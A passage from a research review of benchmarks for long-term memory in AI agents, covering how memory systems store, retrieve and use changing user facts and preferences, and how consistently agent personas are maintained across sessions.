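All these benchmarks evaluate the final reply, so it is hard to tell whether an outdated fact came from the memory store or from the model's handling of the stored facts. *StaleBench* (2026) instead counts outdated facts among the top five entries that a memory system retrieves. One system it examined read 329 statements and made 327 insertions and 375 updates. Although the system overwrote old values in place, it finished with 327 entries, about as many as if it had kept every statement. Some entries had no support in the statements, including a guess that the user was probably interested in cycling.

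Even the count of outdated facts depends on how a test identifies them. When *StaleBench* ran Mem0, the update step rewrote the old entry's text to the current value with a larger model, but changed only the entry's label with a smaller one. A check of the labels alone would count the relabelled entry as current, although the answering model would still read the old fact.

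## Why answers use outdated facts: failures of storage, retrieval and use

Suppose Ana tells the agent that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol, and a month later it recommends a plumber in Leeds. The system may never have stored the move, or may have stored it wrongly. It may have stored "lives in Bristol" but failed to retrieve it when searching for plumbers. Or the model may have had the entry in its context window and used the old address anyway. Ana sees the same bad reply in each case, but the remedies differ, because better extraction does not help if the model does not use a correct entry, and a better model does not help if the entry is missing.

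### Locating the failure

One way to find the faulty step is to substitute a perfect version of it and see how far accuracy rises. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes three conditions. In condition 1 the system works unaided. In condition 2 a perfect retriever picks from the entries that the system wrote. In condition 3 the model receives the parts of the conversation that state the right value and its rivals, so neither the system's store nor its search matters. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies in these conditions, then:

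retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

storage error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

A system that scored 50%, 65% and 90% would lose 15 points to retrieval, 25 to storage and 10 to use.

*MemAudit* (2026) inspects the memory store itself. It gives each simulated user 31 hidden attributes and has the user talk to an agent over a series of tasks. It then tries to reconstruct the attributes from the agent's memory, once with the full store and once through the system's own search. A fact that can be recovered only from the full store points to a retrieval failure, and a fact that can't be recovered either way points to a storage failure.

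*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) finds the cause of a wrong answer by asking the assistant for the user facts the question depends on. If the assistant can state them all, the error counts as a use failure. If it cannot, *AMemGym* checks what it answered when the user last revealed the missing fact. A wrong answer at that point means the assistant never stored the fact, and a correct one means it stored the fact but could no longer retrieve it. The assistant holds the conversations itself, because its replies affect what the user says next and therefore what it can store.

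A tester of a closed product may see only its answers. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses small programs that each follow one faulty rule, and labels a wrong answer by the program whose output it matches. For example, a program that always kept the first value it heard would answer that Ana lives in Leeds. The label describes the error but doesn't prove its cause, since a failed search could also produce "Leeds".

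### Updates that never reach the store

Chen and colleagues measured storage directly with HaluMem, a benchmark with 20 simulated users, about 15,000 facts and 3,467 questions. After each session, GPT-4o compared what the system had stored with HaluMem's lists of the facts and replacements it should have stored. The table gives results for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user.

| System | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
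|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0, graph version | 43.3% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

The systems made a wrong update in at most 1.2% of cases. They mostly made no update at all. Chen and colleagues attribute this to extraction, since a system cannot revise a fact it never recorded. That can only be part of the explanation, because Supermemory extracted nearly as many facts as Mem0 but made a third fewer correct updates. The test may also overstate the storage problem, because the researchers checked for each update by searching the store for the ten entries most similar to it, and a stored update that this search failed to find would count as missing.

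A second version padded each history to a million tokens with unrelated dialogue. Mem0's extraction rate fell from 42.9% to 3.2% and its rate of correct updates fell to 1.5%, yet it still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly. Some questions evidently need little memory, so a score based on answers alone would hide how little Mem0 had stored.

MemOS stored the most but was less selective. In some sessions, the assistant mentions a false memory that the user does not confirm. MemOS correctly ignored 44.9% of these false memories in the shorter histories and 28.9% in the longer ones. Memobase, which stored little of anything, ignored 80.8% and 85.4%, respectively.

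Storage errors can also lead to more storage errors. *WorldMemArena* (2026), which tests agents over long series of tasks, describes cases where early omissions leave less evidence for later answers, and wrong answers then introduce errors into later memory updates.

### MemConflict checks the answer and the entries behind it

Tao and colleagues tested six memory systems on facts that change, facts the user later contradicts by mistake, and preferences that depend on circumstances. They graded each answer and examined the entries the system had retrieved for it.

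The researchers simulated 12 users, each with an average of 52 sessions between January 2022 and December 2025 and about 204,000 tokens of dialogue. In sessions reserved for updates, one or two attributes such as residence or health change, under rules that keep the user's life plausible. For example, health changes more often than residence, and major changes cannot follow each other too closely. When the researchers had a similar fact about someone else, they placed it between two conflicting statements. Human experts checked the dialogues.

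Each question comes immediately after the session that creates the conflict. This timing is favourable for changed facts, because the correct value has just come up, but it is the worst timing for contradicted facts, because the latest statement is false. A system that always trusted the newest statement would get every question about a changed fact right and every question about a contradicted fact wrong.

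An average user has 91 questions about changed facts, 17 about contradicted facts and 17 about conditional preferences. Tao and colleagues report how often the right entry was among the top three. They also give a score for its rank:

rank score = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 if the entry is missing. In the table, "found" is the percentage of questions for which the right entry was in the top three, and "correct" is the percentage of correct answers.

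| System | Changed: found | Changed: correct | Contradicted: found | Contradicted: correct | Conditional: found | Conditional: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 78.4 | 49.7 | 31.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Memobase | 59.3 | 40.6 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| MemOS | 55.5 | 37.9 | 56.9 | 43.8 | 88.9 | 84.5 |
| Letta | 53.9 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 52.1 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 26.4 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
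| Mem0 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 29.2 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 76.7 |

LangMem shows the largest gap between finding a fact and using it. For changed facts, it found the right entry 78% of the time but answered correctly 50% of the time. When it found the right entry, that entry usually came first (the average rank score was 0.90), so poor ranking does not explain the gap.

Tao and colleagues call the difference between the two percentages the "evidence utilization gap". The gap can understate how often a system has the right entry and still answers wrongly, because a system can also answer correctly without the right entry in its top three. For LangMem, this failure occurred on at least 29% of questions and at most 50%, the share it answered wrongly. For most other systems and kinds of conflict, a missing entry was the more common cause of wrong answers.

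Four of the six systems did far better on conditional preferences than on anything else. The reversed form of these questions probably helps, because the preference they name matches one entry better than the other, whereas "Where do I live?" matches an old address and a new one equally well. LangMem and Memobase did badly on conditional preferences. Memobase probably failed to store the condition, because it found the right entry equally often whether the researchers looked at two, three or five entries.

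The systems seldom noticed that a user had contradicted an earlier statement. When Tao and colleagues asked about the contradiction directly, the best system, A-Mem, recognised it in 25% of cases. Memobase answered 41.7% of the questions correctly but recognised only 6.9% of the contradictions. Memobase may sometimes have given a user's true birthplace only because it had failed to store the false one.

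The overall ranking depends on the averaging method. Tao and colleagues give each kind of conflict equal weight, which puts MemOS first with 55.4% and LangMem last with 28.2%. If every question counts equally, MemOS still leads with 45.0%, but LangMem rises to third with 41.0% and Mem0 falls to last with 21.9%. MemOS also came first in HaluMem, and Zhiyu Li, first author of the MemOS paper, co-authored both benchmarks. Among the seven systems compared in *EvalMem*, MemOS came fourth on LoCoMo and sixth on LongMemEval.

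Tao and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Number of entries.** Letta found the right entry 52.4% of the time among its top two and 72.5% among its top five, averaged over the three kinds of conflict. Other systems gained less.
- **Longer histories.** Extra unrelated dialogue lowered every system's accuracy, Mem0's most.
- **Facts about other people.** Removing them helped every system, but large differences between systems remained.
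- **Indirect questions.** When the question did not name the attribute, average accuracy fell by between 1.1 and 2.5 points.
- **Distance.** All six systems did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated the rival statements than when 5 to 10 did.

The effect of indirect questions was small given that the test had only 12 users, but it was in the same direction for all six systems.

MemConflict does not record whether the outdated entry was retrieved along with the correct one. LangMem's model may have received both addresses and picked the wrong one, or it may have received only the correct address and misread it.

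### Stored but not found

*EvalMem* applies a similar diagnosis to seven memory systems. One test searches the store for the fact that the question needs. Another checks whether the system's own search returned that fact high enough in the list and without too much irrelevant text. A third gives the model clean, complete evidence and checks whether it can answer. The table shows, for each step, the percentage of all questions that the system got wrong and that had a fault at that step. A wrong answer can have several faults, so the columns overlap.

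| Benchmark | Storage fault | Retrieval fault | Use fault | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 7.7% | 22.1% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| LongMemEval | 8.5% | 18.3% | 5.4% | 73.4% |
| DynaMem-Bench | 9.7% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 60.8% |

These results depend on a thorough storage check, because a stored fact that the checker misses will look like a storage failure. On LoCoMo, searching with the question alone missed 29.8% of the facts known to be in the store. Adding the original evidence to the search and repeating it in several different ways reduced this to 4.4%.

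Retrieval is the weakest step in *EvalMem*, whereas HaluMem's results point to storage. HaluMem scores every fact a user reveals, including thousands that no question asks about, while *EvalMem* counts only faults that lead to wrong answers. The benchmarks also share only one tested system, MemOS, which stored far more than its rivals in HaluMem.

Often the search can find a fact when asked for it directly but misses it for the question at hand, as with Ana's broken leg and her commute. *MemDerive* (2026) tests for this by asking the system directly for each missing fact, then letting the model answer again with the evidence returned. This corrected between 33% and 52% of the wrong answers from Mem0, Cognee and MemoryOS, but only 9% of those from LightMem, which had lost much of the evidence when it stored the conversations. Giving LightMem the correct evidence raised its accuracy by 39 points.

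Some retrieval failures can be fixed without storing new facts. *EvalMem* reports that adding an extra index of each system's existing entries, including versions worded like questions, raised average accuracy on LoCoMo by 2.5 points. Accuracy peaked when systems retrieved eight to ten entries. With twenty, the search missed fewer facts, but the share of questions with too much irrelevant text rose from 5.5% to 12.5%.

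DynaMem-Bench simulates users whose circumstances change during live conversations. Systems were least accurate, at 47.3%, on cases where a change is later undone, such as an injured leg that heals.

The low rate of use faults may be an underestimate, because the test for them gives the model only the current fact, without the outdated one. A model that answers "Bristol" when given only the new address passes, even if it would have answered "Leeds" when given both addresses. Testing for this error requires controlling exactly what the model is given.

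### The new fact and the old one together

FactConsolidation, the task with numbered facts on which Reddy and Challaram tested their recency rule, suits this purpose. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced it as part of MemoryAgentBench. The task uses pairs of statements from MQuAKE, a dataset of edited facts. Each pair has a true statement, followed later in the list by a rewritten one that contradicts it. The later statement counts as correct, so the correct answer is usually false in the real world. Lists run from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, and a system receives them in pieces with an instruction to memorise each piece.

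Some questions need a single fact, such as the country where a sport began, while others need a chain of facts, such as the place where a person's spouse died. On the longest lists, no memory system answered more than 7% of the chained questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered 28% when given as much of the list as fitted into its context window. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% on the shortest list, which shows the task is possible, but only 14% when the list was 32,000 tokens long. Reddy and Challaram later reached 41% on the longest lists with GPT-4o by resolving conflicting facts at each link of the chain before moving to the next. Most of the remaining failures began with a wrong fact at the first link.

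Retrieval is easy when a question needs only one fact. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) checks only whether the answer appears in the top ten entries. For systems such as LangGraph, the answer appeared there for all 100 single-fact questions on each of the two shorter lists, but for at most 37 of the 100 chained questions, which need more than one fact. Wrong answers to single-fact questions are therefore mostly failures of use.

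Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) studied those failures in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using the shortest list, which has 455 statements and 100 questions. For 74 of the questions, the list contains an older conflicting statement. They ranked the statements by how well their words matched the question and gave the best matches, up to a fixed token limit, to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

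| Limit on evidence | Average number of statements | All questions correct | Questions with an older rival correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45% | 25.7% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40% | 20.3% |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36% | 16.2% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32% | 12.2% |

The newest statement was present every time, so retrieval cannot account for the decline. The outdated statement was also present every time, so the choice was already difficult at the lowest limit, and the additional statements must have made it harder. Accuracy also fell on the 32,000-token list, from 69% at the lowest limit to 58% at the highest.

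To isolate the effect of the outdated statement, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the model four statements for each of the 74 questions. One version contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one. Both used the same instructions, which explained that a higher-numbered statement replaces a conflicting lower-numbered one.

With the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly. With the outdated statement, it answered 33 correctly (44.6%). A larger model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). All 50 answers that changed from right to wrong gave the outdated value. For example, one question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The newest statement names Thomas Kyd, and both models answered Kyd until the older statement, naming Pierre Beaumarchais, was added beside it.

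Beaumarchais is the real author, which illustrates the experiment's main weakness. The outdated values often match what a model learned in training, while the new ones contradict it. Without any statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the 74 questions that have an older value correctly by the benchmark's standard, but it got 19 of the 26 that have none. Its errors might therefore come from relying on what it learned in training rather than from confusion about dates.

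Training alone cannot explain the drop, though, because the same model agreed that the capital of Australia is Oderzo when shown only the new statement. It went back to Canberra when the old statement was also shown, so the outdated statement and the model's knowledge probably reinforced each other. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. A model has no prior knowledge of where Ana lives, so the drop for personal facts could well be smaller than 55 points.

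The exact accuracies also depend on the instructions. Under an earlier prompt that encouraged the model to reply "unknown", it answered 52.7% of questions correctly when given the new statement and three unrelated ones, and 12.2% when the outdated statement was included. The researchers developed the final prompt on the same 74 questions. The automatic scoring also made a few mistakes, such as accepting the outdated "rugby union" because it contains the correct answer, "rugby". None of this casts doubt on the direction of the result, but the experiment covers only two models from one family and conflicts between at most two statements.

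### Telling the model which fact is current

*A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses the term "ghost memory" for a failure in which a model receives old facts, current facts and notes about the change together, with nothing to show which is which. Its benchmark, LTP, has 10 profiles of invented users, whose facts a model cannot have learned in training, and 800 questions, some about the present and others about the past.

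The A-TMA method adds to existing memory systems and changes how they store, retrieve and use facts. When a new fact arrives, a small model picks out stored facts on the same subject that may conflict with it. A larger model then decides whether the new fact replaces any of them. If it does, the system keeps the old fact, marks it as superseded and links the two. When the user asks a question, simple rules determine whether it concerns the past or the present, and the search follows the links to the matching version. Finally, the system labels each entry as current or historical before passing it to the model that writes the answer.

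The researchers also scored each step separately. With the graph-based system Zep, the retrieved entries supported the right answer for 71.1% of questions, but the model answered only 48.0% of the conflict questions correctly. With A-TMA, these figures rose to 80.9% and 72.0%. Accuracy on conflicts rose by 24 points and the quality of the evidence by only about 10, so the labels probably explain much of the gain in accuracy, although the experiment changed several things at once. A-Mem, which already did well, gained less, from 81.2% to 86.0%. The largest gain, from 17.5% to 68.0%, was for InsideOut, which condenses conversations into a single profile and so tends to lose past information.

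The gains did not extend to every kind of question. On LTP's questions about plain facts, Zep's score fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. On LoCoMo's questions about time, its F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, rose from 0.03 to 0.17, but the share of its answers that the LLM judge marked correct fell from 37.1% to 31.8%. All these tests used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to answer the questions. A stronger model might need the labels less, as Qwen3-14B's smaller drop on FactConsolidation suggests.

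## Consistent personas: the user's preferences and the agent's character

A user's address has one current value, which a reply either gets right or doesn't. Much of what an agent should keep consistent across sessions is less definite, both in the user's persona and in the agent's. The user's persona is the agent's understanding of the user, including tastes and habits as well as facts. The agent's persona is its own character, which consists of the developer's description and whatever the agent has since told the user about itself.

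### Tastes change without an announcement

Ana signs a lease on a particular day, but she could lose interest in crime novels over a year without noticing. Her tastes also depend on circumstances, so preferences that seem contradictory may both be true, such as coffee at work and tea at home. She will seldom state her preferences, because people mostly use chatbots to get things done. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. When the user later asks for a Thai dish, the agent suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

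One remark is therefore weaker evidence about a taste than about an address. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for such evidence when they built profiles of 200 users from anonymised social-media records. An explicit action such as a like or a save counted one point towards a preference, and an implicit sign such as a lingering view counted half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit, while a short-term interest needed only 3. They treated an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change of taste. Interests tied to a trip or a purchase could expire when it was over. They chose the thresholds by trial and error on one dataset, but the principle is sound because it keeps a system from recording a passing whim as a change of taste.

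### PrefEval: following a preference without a reminder

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, introduced PrefEval, a benchmark in which an ordinary helpful answer would probably be wrong. A user who dislikes jazz, for example, asks what to do in New Orleans. There are 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, and each preference comes in three forms:

- The user states it in one sentence.
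- The user reveals it by accepting or rejecting options that the agent offers.
- The user lets it slip during a longer conversation about something else.

The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. A language model judged the replies, and a manual check of 200 verdicts found errors in 5%.

Most models followed fewer than 10% of the stated preferences after only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. The researchers then added a sentence, just before the model answered, reminding it to consider the user's preferences. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the preference on one topic, restaurants for travellers.

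| Model | 3,000 tokens, no reminder | 3,000 tokens, reminder | 103,000 tokens, no reminder | 103,000 tokens, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In the short conversations, Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently find the preference but did not use it without a reminder. In the long ones, the reminder no longer helped, so the model probably could no longer find the preference. The reasoning model o1-preview could find the preference at either length but often failed to use it unless reminded. Reminders also led to a new kind of error, in which a model acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that violated it.

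Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when a user changes a preference. They inserted a conflicting preference earlier in the conversation, and models followed the later one more often than when it stood alone. Poikarayil and colleagues, by contrast, found that an outdated statement makes a model more likely to answer wrongly. The usual mistake in PrefEval was to overlook the preference altogether, so a second remark on the same subject probably drew attention to it, which outweighed any confusion between the two.

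All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages say little about current ones.

### PersonaMem: choosing the reply that fits the user now

PrefEval mostly tests preferences that stay the same. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, built PersonaMem around preferences that change. It has 20 invented users and more than 180 histories of 10, 20 or 60 sessions, the longest about a million tokens. In one example, a user who likes pizza discovers a gluten allergy and starts exploring other food. The model has to pick the best of four replies to a new message, where the wrong replies rely on outdated or irrelevant information about the user.

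Fifteen models read histories of up to 128,000 tokens. The best three, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Average accuracy across all fifteen models varied widely with the kind of reply.

| What the correct reply does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recalls why a preference changed | 72% |
| Describes how a preference changed over time | 62% |
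| Recalls a fact that the user shared | 46% |
| Reflects the user's latest preference | 43% |
| Recommends something that fits the current preference | 43% |
| Applies what it knows about the user to a new kind of situation | 36% |
| Suggests something the user has not mentioned before | 18% |

The models were better at recounting a change than at acting on it, as Chao and colleagues also found with STALE. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a question about the whole history encourages a model to work through each step. The format may also help, because the model can mention both the old and the new preference without deciding which one holds.

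Memory systems have since raised the scores. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a system trained to manage its own memory reached 69.2% overall but got only 54.6% of the recommendations right, and A-Mem reached 65.3% overall. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 ones, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% in the original experiment and 40.0% in this one.

### PersonaMem-v2: preferences the user never states

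Users in PersonaMem mostly state their preferences, but *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hides them in everyday requests, such as translating a message or improving an email. The benchmark has 1,000 invented users, more than 20,000 preferences and 5,000 test questions. Each question has four reasonable replies, only one of which suits the user. OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%.

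Cutting the histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversation did not significantly improve performance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in interpreting the hints rather than finding them. The models also relied on stereotypes. They were right about 48.9% of the preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user's background, and 33.0% of those that went against it. They were slightly less accurate on preferences that changed (35.4%) than on those that did not (40.1%), but accuracy on the changing ones varied so much between models that the difference may not be meaningful.

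The models did worst, at 17.5%, when a preference belonged to someone other than the user. If Ana pastes in her sister's message about going vegan and asks for a reply, the agent should not start offering Ana vegan recipes. In November 2026 this was still the hardest category for the commercial agent that *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested on the same benchmark.

Reglos scored 67.7% overall with Qwen3.8-27B writing the answers, and the best rival memory system scored 53.8%. The company was testing its own product, and one component had been trained on other users from the same benchmark. More importantly, most of the lead came from cases where a user had asked the agent to forget something. Reglos chose correctly in 78.1% of these cases and Mem0 in 11.8%. Of the five types of ordinary preference, Reglos led clearly only on therapy background, by 8.4 points, and was within about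 3.5 points of its rivals on the rest.

The same experiments included a baseline with no memory. Jiang and colleagues had tried to exclude questions that a model could answer without the history, yet Qwen3.8-27B got 40.0% right without it and 49.3% with it. Part of any score on this benchmark therefore comes from picking the most likely of four replies.

Scores also depend on how willing a model is to use personal information. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports that many questions offer a choice between a personalised reply and an almost identical generic one, and that GPT-5.6 Luna tends to choose the generic one, apparently because it avoids relying on stereotypes and sensitive details. PersonaMem-v3 corrects for this by also testing restraint. For example, an agent fails if it mentions a food preference when explaining how language models work. On questions about changed or expired preferences,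 GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% when it read the whole history, 56.9% with Mem0 and 79.7% with a text summary that it kept revising. On another task, which asks for local recommendations after the user has moved city without saying so, the eight systems scored between 46.7% and 70.0%.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

A multiple-choice question cannot show whether a model answered wrongly because it forgot. Feng and colleagues therefore tested each of 1,000 preferences twice, in separate conversations. For a user with a pollen allergy, one question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and the other was a request for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. A judge compared the picnic advice with what the same model wrote without memory, and passed it only if it accounted for the allergy better.

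The best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the full history and 54.6% when it used Mem0, so short, extracted notes can make a preference easier to apply as well as to find. Preferences about health and therapy were the least likely to affect the reply, though mistakes there do the most harm.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users stated outright, but only 49.0% of those they mentioned in passing during another task. Inferring preferences is still difficult for newer models. In *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which uses daily traces from real users, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.0% on preferences that users had only implied.

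### An agent that remembers only the user

Suppose Ana also talks to a companion app, in which the agent plays a character called Nell. In one session Nell mentions growing up by the sea. Like most systems, this one extracts facts about the user. It stores nothing about Nell. When Ana asks about Nell's childhood a month later, the context window holds the developer's description of Nell, the entries about Ana and the new question. If the description doesn't mention a childhood, the model will make one up, and may well place it on a farm far inland. Even a perfect record of Ana wouldn't prevent this. An ordinary assistant has the same problem with its own promises and actions, such as agreeing to stop suggesting diets.

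It is harder to decide what counts as a contradiction in an agent's character than in a fact such as an address. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) counts only conflicts in what an agent asserts, such as its age, job or home region. It excludes speaking style, which people vary with the setting, and preferences, values and personality, since a real person can be outgoing and still prefer to stay at home. This definition is narrower than the one in Dialogue NLI, which also counts unlikely combinations of tastes.

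PICON tests agents that imitate people, which researchers use in place of human participants. It follows an old interrogation principle that a false identity eventually breaks down under connected questions. The agent answers ten questions about its life, such as its year of birth and whether it has children. It then answers forty follow-up questions based on its own replies, and finally answers the first ten again. Chained questions can expose contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are compared. One agent named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the year of their marriage.

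An agent that dodges every question never contradicts itself, so the score for internal consistency also takes account of how often it gives a real answer:

IC = 2 × S_coop × S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

S_coop is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer, and S_nc is the share of answers that don't contradict earlier ones. The researchers asked 63 people the same questions. They also asked the agents the opening questions again in a new session, with nothing carried over.

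| Who answered | Free of contradiction | Substantive answers | Internal consistency | Same answers in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Not tested |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
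| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

People had the highest internal consistency, but five of the eight agent groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. People scored higher than those five only because they answered more of the questions. Character.ai, a commercial service, answered readily but contradicted itself far more often.

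The last column is the most relevant to memory. Every group changed some of its answers when it started afresh, even though the questions concerned basic matters that a persona description would often cover. Details that an agent invents in conversation, like Nell's childhood, are not in the description and would presumably change more. The figures for Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter are low partly because these models tended to give irrelevant answers, and each group had only ten personas.

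Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter belong to an older approach, which tries to train consistency into the model. Early researchers used contradiction classifiers to catch inconsistent lines, and by 2023 systems such as Character-LLM focused on staying true to a role profile. Consistent LLM was trained with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, and OpenCharacter was fine-tuned on dialogues by synthetic characters. Their developers reported high consistency, but the two systems had the lowest internal consistency under PICON's questioning. The three best groups overall received their persona in the prompt or through retrieval.

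Training cannot supply a claim that the agent made last month, so the claim has to be in the memory store, with a label showing who said it. Multi-Session Chat kept notes on both speakers, and Reglos marks each entry as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Without the label, the system could attribute Nell's seaside childhood to Ana.

### Keeping a commitment without reciting it

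A character can be true to its past without mentioning it. If Ana once asked Nell not to press her for details when she is upset, Nell should not press her, and saying "I remember you asked me not to pry" would partly defeat the purpose. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) test for this with MemReal-Bench. They distilled patterns from a month of real conversations between users and characters, then had a language model write new dialogues from those patterns. The benchmark has 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations in which the past should affect the reply. A reply passes if it contains a detail or an action that depends on the shared history and that nobody could infer from the latest message alone. For example, a reply can pass by keeping a distance the user asked for, but not by offering general sympathy.

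The table compares several memory systems and two reference conditions, all using the same model to write replies. The last two columns cover situations that depend on the character's principles (52 cases) and on the user's preferences (35 cases).

| Memory given to the model | Direct questions right | Situations handled, all | Character's principles | User's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.7% | 15.4% | 11.4% |
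| Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% | 32.7% | 8.6% |
| SimpleMem | 72.8% | 33.9% | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% | 48.1% | 17.1% |
| MindMem | 82.6% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 42.9% |
| Exactly the memories needed | 96.7% | 50.7% | 61.5% | 20.0% |

Even with exactly the right memories in front of it, the model answered nearly every direct question but handled only half of the situations.

MindMem, the researchers' own system, does better by working out why a memory matters before the model replies. In the background, it keeps notes in 40 categories about the character, the user and their relationship, with each note linked to the conversations that support it. When a message arrives, a small trained model uses these notes to infer what the user needs and follows the links to relevant conversations. Suppose a user who usually wants to be alone when upset has recently been nervous about an interview, and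 now writes "I feel low today". A search for similar text finds the wish for solitude, but MindMem can also find the interview, so the reply can gently ask about it. Without the notes and the guidance drawn from them, MindMem's score fell from 59.0% to 29.7%.

MindMem outscored the reference condition, which received the exact memories, but the model that wrote MindMem's replies also received an interpretation of the situation, so the higher score does not show better retrieval. In 64 of the 100 failed MindMem replies that the researchers examined, the model had the right memory in its input. People also find these judgments difficult. The automatic judge agreed with the majority human verdict on 80% of replies to situations, compared with 93.3% on direct questions.

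### When a character is allowed to change

When an agent stands in for a research participant, nearly any change in what it says about itself is an error. One agent in PICON changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944, and no study could rely on its answers after that. The persona should also stay the same when the conversation restarts, because otherwise two researchers using it would be studying different subjects.

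In PersonaMem-v3, conversations with companion characters deepen over the sessions, and the character should remember earlier exchanges and respond consistently throughout. MindMem revises its notes on both the character and the user, and keeps the evidence for earlier versions. If Nell spoke to Ana after a year exactly as on the first evening, no detector would find a contradiction, but Ana would reasonably feel that their earlier conversations hadn't mattered.

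The two views concern different attributes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A change usually counts as development rather than error if the attribute can change and something in the shared history explains why it did.

| Earlier | Later | Error or development? |
|---|---|---|
| Nell grew up by the sea | She grew up on an inland farm | Error, since a childhood cannot change |
| Nell lives in Cork | She lives in Lisbon | Error, unless the story includes a move |
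| Nell is reserved with Ana | She teases her | Development, if it happened gradually as they talked |
| Nell dislikes crime novels | She enjoys one that Ana recommended | Development, especially if she admits the change |
| Nell agreed not to press Ana for details | She presses her | Error, unless Ana has lifted the request |

Neither benchmark properly tests the third and fourth rows. PICON leaves out personality and preferences. MemReal-Bench evaluates one reply at a time, so it cannot show whether a character changed for a good reason or drifted towards agreeing with the user.

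Resolving a contradiction also works differently for a character than for a user. Ana has a real birthplace, and the agent can ask her what it is. Nell's childhood exists only in her developer's description and in what she has told Ana, so if the description doesn't settle the contradiction, the earlier claim should normally stand, because Ana may remember it. But if an assistant that does not play a character once told Ana that it grew up by the sea, it should admit in a later session that this was false. Storing the claim as an established fact would make that admission less likely.

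## How reliable the measurements are

Most accuracy figures for remembered facts and personas come from tests with fictional users, in which an LLM judge compares answers with an answer key. Errors in the judge's verdicts, the key or the invented conversations can change a score by several points, and memory systems often differ by only a few points.

### How often judges and people agree

Researchers check a judge by having people grade the same answers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this most thoroughly in *LAZYMEM*, while testing their own memory system. Three annotators reviewed all 5,068 of the judge's verdicts on 13 methods. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 484 answers in *MEMLENS*, which tests memory of conversations that include images. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) also had judges decide in *Locomo-Plus* whether a reply respects something the user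 only implied. For example, a user who is avoiding distractions before an exam asks much later whether to start a new TV series.

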